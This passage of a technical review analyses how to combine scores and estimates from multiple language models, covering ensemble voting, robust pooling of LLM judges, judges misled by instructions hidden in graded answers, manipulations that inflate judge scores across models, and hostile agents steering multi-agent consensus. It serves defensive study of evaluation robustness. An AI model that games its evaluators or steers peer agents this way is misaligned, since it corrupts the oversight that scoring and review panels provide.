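| Group | Medical questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Most accurate five (medical) or six (MMLU), by vote | 17.0% | 14.5% |
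| Greedy choice of five (medical) or six (MMLU) | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| All twelve (medical) or thirteen (MMLU), by vote | 18.9% | 17.4% |

Voting with every available model was worse than using the best one alone. In one medical run, the greedy method picked two OpenAI models and then one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, while choosing by accuracy led to four OpenAI models in a row.

The gains are small. The gain of 0.8 percentage points on the medical questions is about 13 of the 1,673 test items, and five was the best group size on those same items. On a third dataset of film reviews, where ρ averaged 0.90, the differences between methods were within the noise.

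The greedy groups also replace the plain vote with a lookup. For each pattern of yes and no answers, they choose the answer that was right more often in the earlier data. Five models can produce only 32 patterns, but twelve can produce 4,096, too many to estimate well from about 6,700 examples. With all twelve models, the lookup was wrong 18.8% of the time, no real improvement on the vote.

The medical results fit the theory fairly well. The twelve models averaged 74.6% accuracy and a ρ of 0.55, which gives an error floor of 18.6%, just below their vote's error rate of 18.9%. The greedy group could fall below that floor because the formula assumes equally accurate models, and most of the group's five models were more accurate than average.

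A designer can also change how many yes votes approval requires. With yes/no reports, this amounts to sorting the reports and taking one other than the middle one. Li and Hai assigned different penalties to wrong approvals and wrong rejections and chose the threshold with the lowest expected penalty. Compared with a simple majority, this cut the average penalty by 13% when they assumed independent errors and by 16% when they used the measured correlations. Most of the reduction came from taking the penalties into account, which doesn't require knowing how the models' errors are related.

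## Panels of model judges with some corrupted scores

Besides misjudging an answer, a model that grades text may return something the system cannot read as a score, give every answer top marks, or follow an instruction hidden in the answer it is grading. Acharya and colleagues tested how well panels of judges work when some scores are corrupted in these ways. They compared the mean, which the Panel of LLM Evaluators uses, with the geometric median of the judges' score lists, a method they call RoPoLL.

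### The corruption model and the geometric median

Acharya and colleagues describe failures with Huber's contamination model, a standard tool in statistics since the 1960s. On each item, a judge fails with probability α. A working judge's scores are the true scores plus random errors that average zero, while a failed judge's scores can be anything, including the values that do the most damage. The system has the scores but no record of which judges failed. Huber's model leaves out errors that working judges share, because it assumes their scores are right on average.

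RoPoLL finds the geometric median by repeated weighted averaging, a procedure called the Weiszfeld iteration. Suppose three judges rate an answer's accuracy and clarity from 0 to 5. Two return (3, 4) and (4, 3), but the third fails and returns (0, 0).

1. Start at the mean of the three lists, (2.33, 2.33).
2. Measure the distance from this point to each list. The distances are 1.80, 1.80 and 3.30.
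3. Weight each list by one divided by its distance, which gives 0.56, 0.56 and 0.30.
4. Move to the weighted average, (2.75, 2.75), and repeat from step 2.

The next points are (3.01, 3.01), (3.13, 3.13) and (3.19, 3.19), and the procedure settles at (3.21, 3.21). By then the failed judge has 8% of the weight, compared with a third in the mean. The average of the two working judges is (3.5, 3.5), and the median of each score taken separately is (3, 3). A real program also sets a minimum distance so that it never divides by zero.

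A theorem limits how far a failed judge can pull the result. If a share 1 − a of the lists lie within a distance r of the truth, and a is below one half, the geometric median lies within

r(1 − a)/√(1 − 2a)

of the truth, wherever the other lists are. With one failed judge out of three, this is 1.15r. The limit grows to 3.6r when 49% of the lists are outside the distance r, and at one half there is no limit.

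### Four kinds of corruption at rates up to 50%

The experiments used 13 open models with 4 to 675 billion parameters and three sets of graded answers. In HelpSteer 2, human raters scored 1,000 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored 1,000 answers from 1 to 5 on four attributes. In HelpSteer 3, each item has one score from −4 to 4 for how strongly people preferred one answer to another. The full set has 2,017 items, but according to a note on the released data, the experiments used 100.

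Acharya and colleagues formed four panels of three judges from the smaller models. They replaced each judge's scores on each item with corrupted ones at a fixed rate between 0% and 50%, and measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical distance from the reference scores. They also tested the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each attribute separately.

| Corruption | What a failed judge returns | Geometric median compared with the mean | Coordinate-wise median |
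|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | within 0.3 points | close to the geometric median |
| Inverted | the scale maximum minus the true score | within 0.3 points | close to the geometric median |
| Random extremes | the lowest or highest score, at random for each attribute | lower error at rates of 10% and above | worse than the geometric median |
| Off the scale | values centred ten points above the truth, with extremely long tails | error 10 to 1,000 times lower at rates of 10% and above | close to the geometric median |

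The off-scale results matter least in practice, although they look the most impressive. On HelpSteer 2, with 40% of the scores corrupted, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was about 9.2. The scale runs from 0 to 4, so always answering 2 would have given a smaller error than either. The corrupted scores were also drawn from a distribution with no finite variance, so a few extreme draws determine the mean's error, and another run could give a very different ratio between the two errors.

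With 30% of scores corrupted by random extremes, the 38-billion-parameter panel had an error of 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the mean. This 19% reduction is the study's best evidence for switching from the mean to the geometric median, since both methods used the same judges and scores. The study also compares the 1.18 with an error of 1.55 for Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters. But 30% of that judge's scores were also corrupted, so the comparison mostly shows the value of having other judges to compensate.

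Acharya and colleagues use an answer whose true scores are (2.5, 2.5) to explain why the coordinate-wise median does worse here. A failed judge returns (0, 5), and each score looks plausible by itself. But three other judges in the example are close to the truth, so the coordinate-wise median would ignore the failed judge too. The two methods differ mainly when two of the three judges fail.

### When two of three judges fail

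In one passage of the study, the geometric median has a small advantage throughout for zeros and inverted scores. In another, the difference is up to 0.3 in either direction, which is not negligible, since the gain with random extremes was 0.27. Acharya and colleagues attribute the near-tie to corruption that leaves the average score unchanged. That can't be right for zeros on HelpSteer 2 or UltraFeedback, where zero is at or below the bottom of the scale and would lower the average.

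A more likely reason is that panels of three often lose their honest majority. Suppose working judges are exactly right and every failed judge misses by the same amount D, independently of the others. If two or three judges fail, the median misses by the full D. The mean misses by D/3 for each failed judge. For a failure rate α, the mean squared errors are

mean: D²(α + 2α²)/3

median: D²(3α² − 2α³)

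The two are equal at α = 1/6, so the median has the lower squared error only when fewer than about 17% of the scores are corrupted:

| Corruption rate | At least two of three fail | RMSE of the mean | RMSE of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.20 D | 0.17 D |
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.31 D | 0.32 D |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.40 D | 0.46 D |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.49 D | 0.59 D |
| 50% | 50% | 0.58 D | 0.71 D |

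The median is still exactly right more often than the mean. At a 30% failure rate, the median is correct on 78% of items, while the mean is correct only on the 34% where no judge fails. The mean has the lower squared error because squaring heavily penalises the median's occasional large misses. With nine judges, the crossover, above which the mean has the lower squared error, rises to a failure rate of about 32%, because a majority of nine is less likely to fail by chance. Real judges also make errors of their own, which would shift the crossover.

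This also suggests why random extremes gave a different result. Two judges that return all zeros agree, so they outvote the third. Two judges that choose extremes at random for five attributes return the same list only 1 time in 32, so they usually don't form a false majority that sets the geometric median. Robust rules handle corrupted judges much better when those judges disagree with each other.

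### "Unbounded bias" on a bounded scale

The theoretical argument against the mean is that any corruption rate above zero can give it an unlimited bias. If judge i fails with probability αᵢ and its failed scores average μᵢ, the mean of N judges has an average error of

[α₁(μ₁ − t) + … + α_N(μ_N − t)]/N,

where t is the true score. To produce a bias of B, it is enough for one judge to fail with an average score NB/αᵢ above the truth. Adding judges doesn't help, because the failed score can move further out to compensate.

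Like the breakdown point, this argument assumes that scores can take any value. On a scale with a range of K points, replacing a share ε of the scores shifts the mean by at most εK. If 20% of the scores on a scale from 0 to 4 are corrupted, the mean shifts by at most 0.8 points. For an answer with a true score of 3, the mean can fall by at most 0.6 points or rise by at most 0.2. Errors of this size are still worth preventing.

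A system can enforce the limit by rejecting numbers outside the scale or moving them to the nearest end of it. The judges in the study rarely gave such numbers. Before any corruption was injected, the HelpSteer 2 scores ranged from −1 to 4, so none was more than one point off the scale.

### Failures that happen without an attacker

Acharya and colleagues counted natural failures, meaning outputs that their program could not read as scores. These made up 0.6% of outputs on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, where the smallest judge's failure rate was 33%. Recording a failure as a zero turns it into a corrupted score. It is simpler to treat the score as missing, as they did in their tests without injected corruption. A robust rule is more useful against scores that look valid but are wrong, but the study doesn't measure how often these occur.

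Without corruption, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. If the judges' errors were independent and normal, the median of three would have an error about 16% higher than the mean's. The actual increase was probably smaller because the judges shared much of their error.

As a control, Acharya and colleagues replaced some scores with harmless ones, equal to the reference score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The mean did slightly better than both medians. All three rules became more accurate as the share of replaced scores grew, presumably because the injected scores were better than the judges' own. The injected scores also had independent errors, unlike those of real judges. The control supports the claim that a robust rule helps against biased failures but not against imprecision, but it can't show which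 of these problems real panels have.

*DLawBench* shows how much the choice between median and mean matters when no one has deliberately corrupted the scoring. Its judges, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score 26 models that interview a simulated client and write a legal memo. On a scale from 0 to 1, switching from the median to the mean would change a score by an average of 0.035 to 0.066, depending on the category.

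With three scores in order, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ s₃, the difference between the two rules is

mean − median = [(s₃ − s₂) − (s₂ − s₁)]/3.

An average change of 0.066 therefore means that one outer judge is typically about 0.2 further from the middle judge than the other is. These disagreements are substantial, but the comparison has no correct scores, so the lone judge may have noticed something that the other two missed.

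The changes also have no sign, so they don't show whether a score rose or fell. If one judge is always the strictest, switching to the mean would lower every model's score by a similar amount and leave the ranking nearly the same. If different judges are outliers for different models, the ranking could change, because neighbouring models are sometimes only 0.003 apart.

*DLawBench* uses the median of its judges' scores for most models, but the mean for eight of the 26, including the top five. Those eight have only two judges each, because judges do not score models from their own company. An error by one judge moves the mean by half the size of the error, so the top five scores are less protected against a bad judge than scores that use the median.

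### How far a minority can move the median

A corrupted minority can move the median only within the range of the honest reports. To see how far, suppose that the honest reports in a large group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share ε of all reports is corrupted, and all of these are too high. Half of all reports lie below the median, and these are all honest. Since honest reports make up only 1 − ε of the total, the median moves to the point that has a share 0.5/(1 − ε) of the honest reports below it. The shift is

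σΦ⁻¹(0.5/(1 − ε)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 20% of the reports are corrupted, 62.5% of the honest reports lie below the median, and it moves up by 0.32σ. With 40% corrupted, it moves by 0.97σ.

Corrupted reports only have to lie above the new median to have their full effect on it. With 20% corrupted, reports half a standard deviation too high would shift the median as much as absurdly high ones, and a filter that looks for outliers would not find these smaller errors.

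No other rule that uses only the reports can guarantee a smaller shift. The reason comes from Acharya and colleagues' proof that every rule has a minimum error. With 20% corruption, two groups whose true values are 0.64σ apart can produce exactly the same distribution of reports. Any rule then gives the same answer for both groups, so it misses at least one true value by at least 0.32σ.

On a bounded scale, however, the mean can sometimes do better against a particular attack. The table below assumes honest scores that average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 4:

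| Corrupted share | Median, in either direction | Mean, if all corrupted scores are 4 | Mean, if all corrupted scores are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

An attacker trying to inflate an already high score has little room to move the mean, and when 40% of the scores are corrupted, the median moves further. The mean is much more vulnerable to attempts to lower the score. The median is safer when the attack could go in either direction, and its advantage is largest when honest judges agree closely.

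### Two bad jurors out of five

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, make a stronger claim for the median. Their system checks medical answers with five models, called jurors. Each juror scores seven kinds of harm, such as false information or a loss of privacy, from 0 to 1. The system takes the median score for each kind and labels the answer critical if any median reaches 0.4. They state that up to two unreliable or hostile jurors cannot corrupt the verdict, because the result would equal the median of the three reliable ones.

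Suppose two of five jurors are bad, and the three honest scores are h₁ ≤ h₂ ≤ h₃. The median is the middle honest score, h₂, only if the bad jurors err in opposite directions, one scoring very low and the other very high. If both score very high, the median is h₃, the highest honest score. If both score very low, it is h₁. When honest scores are normally distributed, h₃ is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the honest mean.

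The claim relies on the fact that changing the highest and lowest of five scores doesn't change the median, as long as they remain the highest and lowest. However, two bad scores at the same end can change the median.

One of the paper's own examples shows how the verdict can change. A 14-year-old girl has returned from Indonesia with fever, diarrhoea and a rash, and the question asks which organism is responsible. The model answers that it is *Salmonella* Typhi, the cause of typhoid fever. The jurors' scores for informational harm were:

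| Ministral | Gemma | Nemotron | OLMo | Qwen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

No other kind of harm had a median above 0.20, so the critical verdict depends on this row. Suppose that Gemma and OLMo had been corrupted and returned 0. The three uncorrupted scores are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, and their median of 0.50 is still critical. But the median of all five scores is now 0.30, so the answer passes. It passes for six of the ten pairs of corrupted jurors, which are all the pairs that don't include Ministral. Ministral also wrote the answer, so in those six cases the answer's author would in effect determine the verdict.

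In the paper's other worked example, no juror scored any kind of harm above 0.30. Two bad jurors could not make that answer critical, because the highest honest score for every kind of harm is below the 0.4 threshold. In general, two bad jurors can change the outcome for one kind of harm only if the three honest jurors' scores fall on both sides of the threshold. With several kinds of harm, raising a false alarm is easier than hiding real harm, because a single median of 0.4 is enough for a critical verdict.

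The jurors' scoring habits make such splits more likely. Averaged over all the answers, Qwen's scores for informational harm were 0.4 times the panel's average, and Nemotron's were 1.39 times that average. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa present the median as the solution to these differences. The median limits the effect of any one juror, but a wide spread among honest jurors also gives two corrupted ones room to move the result.

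### Failures that strike together

The number of corrupted judges, treated as fixed so far, varies in practice from item to item, so the median's protection depends on how often a majority of judges are corrupted. Suppose that each of nine judges fails on 10% of items. Five or more will fail together on only 0.09% of items if their failures are independent, but on 10% if a single cause makes all nine fail at once.

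Even a rare shared cause can make majority failures much more common. Suppose each judge fails on 10% of items. On 1% of items, a shared cause makes every judge fail, and all other failures are independent. A majority then fails on 1.06% of items, about twelve times as many as if all failures were independent. Adding judges would reduce only the 0.06% that comes from independent failures.

Acharya and colleagues corrupted each judge's scores independently, so their experiments do not test joint failures. But they did measure how often the judges' real errors coincide. They counted a judge as accurate on an item if its scores lay within a chosen distance of the reference, and correlated these yes/no results between judges. The average correlation was 0.45 to 0.53, depending on the dataset and the distance. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference scores.

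A correlation alone does not determine how often a majority fails. The middle row of the next table uses the beta-binomial model, a common choice, in which each item has its own failure probability and judges fail independently given that probability. As before, each judge fails on 10% of items:

| How failures are related | Majority of three fails | Majority of nine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.09% |
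| Correlation of 0.5 | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| One cause hits all judges | 10% | 10% |

Going from three judges to nine cuts the risk by a factor of about 30 if the judges fail independently, but hardly changes it if their failures have a correlation of 0.5.

RoPoLL comes with a mathematical guarantee for correlated judges, but it is too weak to help here. It limits the geometric median's error with a probability of at least

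1 − 1/(β²m),

where m is the effective number of judges and β is a safety margin, the extra share of inaccurate judges that the limit allows for. The margin must be below one half, so the probability is above zero only if m is greater than 4. Three judges with the measured correlations have an effective number of 1.45 to 1.58. At a correlation of 0.45, no panel of any size can exceed 2.2.

Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails for three judges. They suggest it would become useful with 10 to 30 judges, a correlation of about 0.2 and a margin of 0.2. But that margin requires an effective number of judges above 25, and a correlation of 0.2 limits the effective number to 5. Their version for independent judges is not much stronger for small panels. With three judges and a margin of 0.2, it guarantees only a 6% probability that the limit holds.

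*No-Harm-Jury* shows how a shared cause can corrupt every juror's score. The answering model returned nothing for 98 of the 1,000 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For those questions, the program skipped the jurors and stored a zero for every juror and every kind of harm. The median of five zeros is zero, so including these items would have counted almost 10% of the MedQA answers as perfectly harmless. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa noticed the empty answers and left them out of the analysis.

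The program's backup procedure may be another shared cause. When the program could not read a juror's score, it asked for a simpler rating, first from 0 to 10 and then as low, medium or high. It recorded "high" as 0.4, the threshold for a critical verdict, so three such ratings in one row are enough to flag an answer. Jurors gave 1,751 scores in words (1.8% of the total), 1,284 of them for MedQA. If long or unusual answers tend to trigger the backup for several jurors, these scores will cluster on the same items.

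Working jurors can also make the same mistake. In the typhoid example, four of the five gave scores of 0.50 or more, and where they gave a reason, it was mostly that the answer named a single diagnosis. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa point out that the case is a textbook presentation of typhoid fever, so the verdict may be a false alarm. The system labelled 13.4% of the MedQA answers as critical, but without doctors' ratings, the share that was really dangerous is unknown.

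### One manipulated answer, several judges

Deliberate manipulation is especially likely to affect several judges at once, even if they don't communicate, because they all read the same submission. An attacker who wants a better grade for an essay or a higher rank for a model only has to control the text under review and doesn't need access to any of the judges.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 kinds of manipulation and 8 defences across 13 models. They started from deliberately poor answers to tasks in translation, programming, mathematics and other subjects. When the judge scored a single answer, a manipulation succeeded if it raised the score. When the judge compared the poor answer with a good reference answer, the manipulation succeeded only if the judge preferred the poor one.

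Several kinds of manipulation had high success rates across many tasks and judge models. The strongest also transferred best between models. An attacker who develops a manipulation against one model can therefore expect it to have some effect on others, even without knowing which models are on the panel.

How often a manipulation defeats a panel depends on how the judges' mistakes overlap, as well as on its success rate against each judge. Suppose that a type of manipulated answer misleads each of three judges 60% of the time. If the judges' mistakes are independent, it misleads at least two of them 65% of the time. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. To predict how well a median or a majority vote would resist manipulation, a designer needs to count how many judges each manipulated answer misleads, instead of averaging success rates over judges.

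How much a manipulation raises scores matters as well as how often it succeeds. If it raises two of three scores slightly, the median can't exceed the higher of the two altered scores, so a success in the single-answer format may not change a decision. But if two judges give a poor answer full marks, the median is also full marks, while the third judge's low score still lowers the mean.

The defence that reduced successful manipulation most also made the judges considerably worse at grading honest answers. Having a language model screen each answer first offered a better balance but required an extra model call per answer. Screening also protects the whole panel at once, though the panel then depends on one more model that an attacker can try to mislead. A commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform resisted the standard manipulations, but Li and colleagues still inflated its scores with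 inputs tuned for the purpose.

No model family was consistently the most resistant to manipulation, and reasoning models had no reliable advantage. The wording of the judge's instructions also had a large effect. A panel whose judges differ in both model and instructions may therefore be harder to mislead with a single input than one that sends every judge the same prompt. Unlike hostile agents in a discussion, the judges also can't spread a manipulation to one another.

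## Agents that exchange numbers before they settle on one

In many systems, agents read one another's estimates and revise their own before any rule combines them. A corrupted agent can then change what the honest agents report, as well as submit a bad report itself. A median taken afterwards is calculated only from the revised reports.

### How honest agents drift

Four honest agents estimate 48, 50, 51 and 53, and a hostile fifth reports 100. The median is 51. Now let the agents talk first. In each round, every honest agent replaces its estimate with the mean of all five, while the hostile agent repeats 100:

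| Rounds of discussion | Honest estimates | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48, 50, 51, 53 | 51 |
| 1 | all 60.4 | 60.4 |
| 2 | all 68.3 | 68.3 |
| 5 | all 83.8 | 83.8 |
| 10 | all 94.7 | 94.7 |

The median still lies within the range of the honest reports, as it must when hostile agents are a minority. But after one round, every honest report is higher than the highest honest starting value.

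Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, prove the general version. If agents keep averaging and give no lasting weight to their first belief, one agent that never moves eventually draws every agent connected to it to its own value. A lasting weight on the first belief limits the damage. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which comes from research on human discussion, includes such a weight, γ. A simple version is

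new estimate = γ × first estimate + (1 − γ) × mean of all current estimates.

With γ = 0.5, the honest agents in the example settle between 57.5 and 60, and the median is 59. With γ = 0.2, the median ends at 72.6.

The attacker's influence also depends on its position in the network. Suppose the four honest agents in a group of five give 80% of their weight to what they hear. Under Abedini and colleagues' formulas, the attacker's value has 60% of the weight in the final average if everyone hears everyone equally, and 84% if the honest agents hear only the attacker. Adding honest agents reduces the attacker's weight toward zero in the first case, but only toward 80% in the second.

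Language models differ in how closely they follow such formulas. Abedini and colleagues found that several model families matched them well. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), the formula fitted DeepSeek V3 much better than Mistral Large, and agents gave others' opinions more than 80% of the weight on average.

Newer models can be much harder to sway. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) measures how often agents raise a numerical audit estimate when someone asks for a higher one. A peer's request increased that rate by 15 percentage points among six GPT-6 and Claude models, and by 100 points for the smaller Gemma 4 31B.

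A group can also drift without a hostile member. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test of very pliable agents whose opinions initially averaged 0.50. Groups running on GPT-5.4 agreed on 0.50, but those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 0.15 and those on Llama 4 Scout on 0.01. The paper attributes the drift to each model misreading other agents' opinions in its own typical direction, with the misreadings adding up over the rounds. Once every agent has settled on 0.01, the choice of pooling rule can't correct the drift, because the mean, median, trimmed mean and vote are all 0.01.

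A group can lose independent information when its agents communicate, even if they communicate accurately. If the final estimate is a weighted average of the starting ones, with weights q₁ to qₙ, the effective number of estimates is 1/(q₁² + … + qₙ²). For example, suppose one of ten agents talks with all the others, and they talk only with it. After long discussion, the central agent's first estimate has half the weight and each of the others has 1/18, so the effective number is 3.6. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, prove that when agents attend almost only to the most influential members, the effective number can stay below 8 however large the group grows. Their proof covers a simplified averaging model, not actual language models.

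### A number game that mostly ran out of time

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether agents can settle on a number. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents send everyone a proposal with a short justification, then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds only if all honest agents hold the same number and that number was one of their starting values.

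Without any hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded. The groups had 4, 8 or 16 members, and the success rate fell from 46.6% with 4 members to 33.3% with 16. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Warning the Qwen3-14B agents that hostile agents might be present cut their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones, so between a ninth and a third of the group was hostile. A single hostile agent made the success rate collapse. Nearly all the failures were games that ran out of time rather than games that stopped on an invalid result.

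This is weak evidence that hostile agents can't steer a group to a wrong number, because these agents were instructed only to prevent agreement, and a missed deadline counted as a win for them. The voting rule made this easier. With four hostile agents among twelve, stopping takes eight votes, so one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going. The study also used only two fairly small models from 2025.

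The honest agents had no evidence or other reason to prefer one number over another. In games without hostile agents, a program that always picked the lowest starting value would have succeeded every time, with no discussion. When there were hostile agents, the median of the first proposals would at least have stayed within the range of the honest agents' values, although it might have been a number that only a hostile agent had proposed.

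### Trimming in every round

The drift in the first example stops if agents discard extreme values each time they update. The best-known method is W-MSR, short for Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, which engineers developed for networks of simple devices. It assumes that no honest agent hears from more than F hostile ones. As Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, describe it, each honest agent does the following in every round:

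1. Sort the neighbours' values together with its own.
2. Drop the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are F or fewer.
3. Drop the F lowest of the values below its own, or all of them if there are F or fewer.
4. Move to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

With the same five agents, F = 1 and equal weights, the agent at 51 drops 48 and 100 and moves to 51.3, the mean of 50, 51 and 53. The agents at 50 and 53 move to the same value. The agent at 48 has no lower value to drop, so it drops only 100 and moves to 50.5, the mean of 48, 50, 51 and 53. Further rounds bring it up to 51.3 as well. The other agents drop the hostile agent's 100 in every round.

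An honest agent's value stays within the range of the honest starting values. If an agent kept a value higher than every honest value, the F values it dropped from the top would also be higher than every honest value. The agent would then have F + 1 hostile neighbours, one more than the assumption allows. A one-shot median gives similar protection, and neither method removes an error that all the honest agents share.

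Agreement also depends on who hears whom. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. W-MSR is guaranteed to bring the honest agents to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. When every agent hears every other, a network of n agents is n/2-robust, rounded up, so five agents are enough for F = 1 and nine for F = 2. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) adds that for every F there is a 2F-robust network in which W-MSR fails.

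Many connections don't guarantee agreement, as *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) points out. Suppose two teams of five start at 40 and 60, and each agent hears its four teammates and one member of the other team. With F = 1, every agent drops the only value it hears from the other team, so the teams never agree, even though no agent is hostile.

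A language model won't reliably carry out these steps just because a prompt describes the goal, but a program can filter the messages before the model reads them. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tests such filters in a consensus game for language-model agents. Without filters, the agents often failed to agree, even when less than a third of the group was hostile. The filters restored agreement when every agent received messages from all the others, and improved it in sparser networks that met the robustness condition.

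### Trimming written answers

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to answers that an agent can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. An extreme number isn't necessarily wrong in such problems, so agents trim by quality instead of size. Each agent grades its own answer and its neighbours' from 0 to 1. It drops up to F of the lowest-graded answers that fall below its own grade, then reads the rest and revises its answer. Because agents trim only at the low end, the method requires an (F + 1)-robust network.

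The comparison system weights answers by the confidence that each sender states, and the hostile agents always stated full confidence. In the first two tests below, a group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile one. In the third, four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three hostile ones. The ranges cover different networks:

| Problems | One strong agent before discussion | Honest majority, trimming by grade | Honest majority, stated confidence |
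|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68% | 73–75% | 47–50% |
| AIME 2025 | 74–78% | 77–83% | 0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 100% | 93% | 10% |

The results show how dangerous it is to trust a sender's own confidence, but they are weaker evidence for discussion. In the HMMT test, all four strong agents were right on every problem before they talked, so a plain vote on the seven first answers would have scored 100%. Trimming limited the loss from discussion to seven percentage points, but the agents would have avoided that loss by voting without discussion. Six rounds also take 91 model calls per problem, compared with seven for a vote.

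The hostile agents only passed on answers from a weak model and did not try to mislead the graders. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may grade correct answers low and discard them. That risk seems greater when agents estimate a price or make a forecast, because they have no proof to check.

### Scoring answers without a discussion

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system that avoids most of the exposure by keeping agents apart. Worker agents answer a question separately. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest result. Evaluators exchange scores only so that each can compute this median, and they don't revise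 their scores afterward.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, the system answered 71 correctly. Jo and Park report scores of 64 and 50 for two methods in which agents vote on one leader's proposal, but they didn't run those votes. They assumed that one method would accept an answer ranked about a third of the way down the list and the other an answer halfway down. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the evaluators' top-ranked answers were better than the ones they ranked lower.

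On a single question, Jo and Park also tested hostile evaluators, which gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. With eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when there were up to six hostile ones, but it chose the hostile worker's answer when there were seven.

The published scores suggest that the ordinary median of the total scores would have held against seven hostile evaluators out of fifteen, which is still a minority. It would be 66 out of 100 for each of the two best honest answers and at most 39 for the hostile one. The geometric median probably failed because the hostile evaluators' score lists are identical, while the honest ones point in different directions. A geometric median behaves as if every report pulled on it with equal force. Eight honest pulls outweigh seven hostile ones if they line up, but not if they typically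 point about 29 degrees or more away from their common direction. The honest pulls can't spread out like this on a single scale, such as the total score.

Jo and Park suggest that evaluators could debate over several rounds to bring honest scores closer together. Closer scores would leave a hostile minority less room to move the result, but the debate would also let hostile evaluators influence the honest ones.

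### Groups of three that talk before averaging

Discussion has worked better when no agent is hostile. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' experiments showed gains for mixed groups but none for copies of one model. Each model first answered alone. Groups of three, with one small model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then chatted for up to ten rounds in messages of about seven words and tried to agree. In all but the forecasting study, each agent then read the conversation and answered alone again.

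Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared the average of several groups' agreed answers with the average of all those groups' first individual answers:

| Task | Items | Agreed answers averaged | Individual answers averaged | Gain within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting disks in a jar | 14 | 12 | 36 | 0.40 |
| Judging conference papers | 100 | 6 | 18 | 0.25 |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 25 | 6 | 18 | 0.30 |
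| Forecasting the 2026 football World Cup | 44 | 4 | 12 | 0.29 |

The agreed answers were more accurate on all four tasks. The last column gives each group's gain over the average of its own three first answers, in standard deviations of the difference, and these gains are modest. In the jar task, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to 2.5. Agents that saw only the other two members' numbers improved less than agents that talked, so exchanging reasons as well as numbers seems to have helped.

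The paper's p-values of around 10⁻⁸³ come from comparing many random subsamples of the same answers, so they don't show how well the result would hold on new questions. The item-by-item comparisons are better evidence. The agreed forecasts were more accurate on 31 of the 44 World Cup questions (p = 0.0016), and the agreed suspicion scores were more accurate on 19 of the 25 sabotage cases.

Part of the World Cup gain may have come from discussion making agents more confident in the favourite. The study scored the probability given to the betting market's favourite, and favourites won 35 of the 44 events, so greater confidence alone would have improved the score. In the sabotage task, discussion does not appear to have made agents more suspicious of everything, because the scores for harmless behaviour hardly changed. The highest average for any harmless case was 2.7 out of 10 before discussion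 and 2.8 after it.

Google's model, forecasting alone, beat the World Cup forecasts that the groups agreed on, although it was the weakest of the three models on the papers and sabotage tasks. The groups contained no hostile members, so the gains from discussion don't show that it is safe when one agent is corrupted.

### Agreement that does not track accuracy

All but 3 of the 1,244 mixed groups in those studies reached agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, shows why this agreement is not reassuring. Shao used agents to replay 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent replaced one person and began with that person's answer. In the main experiment, the agents ran on a DeepSeek model in either chat or reasoning mode.

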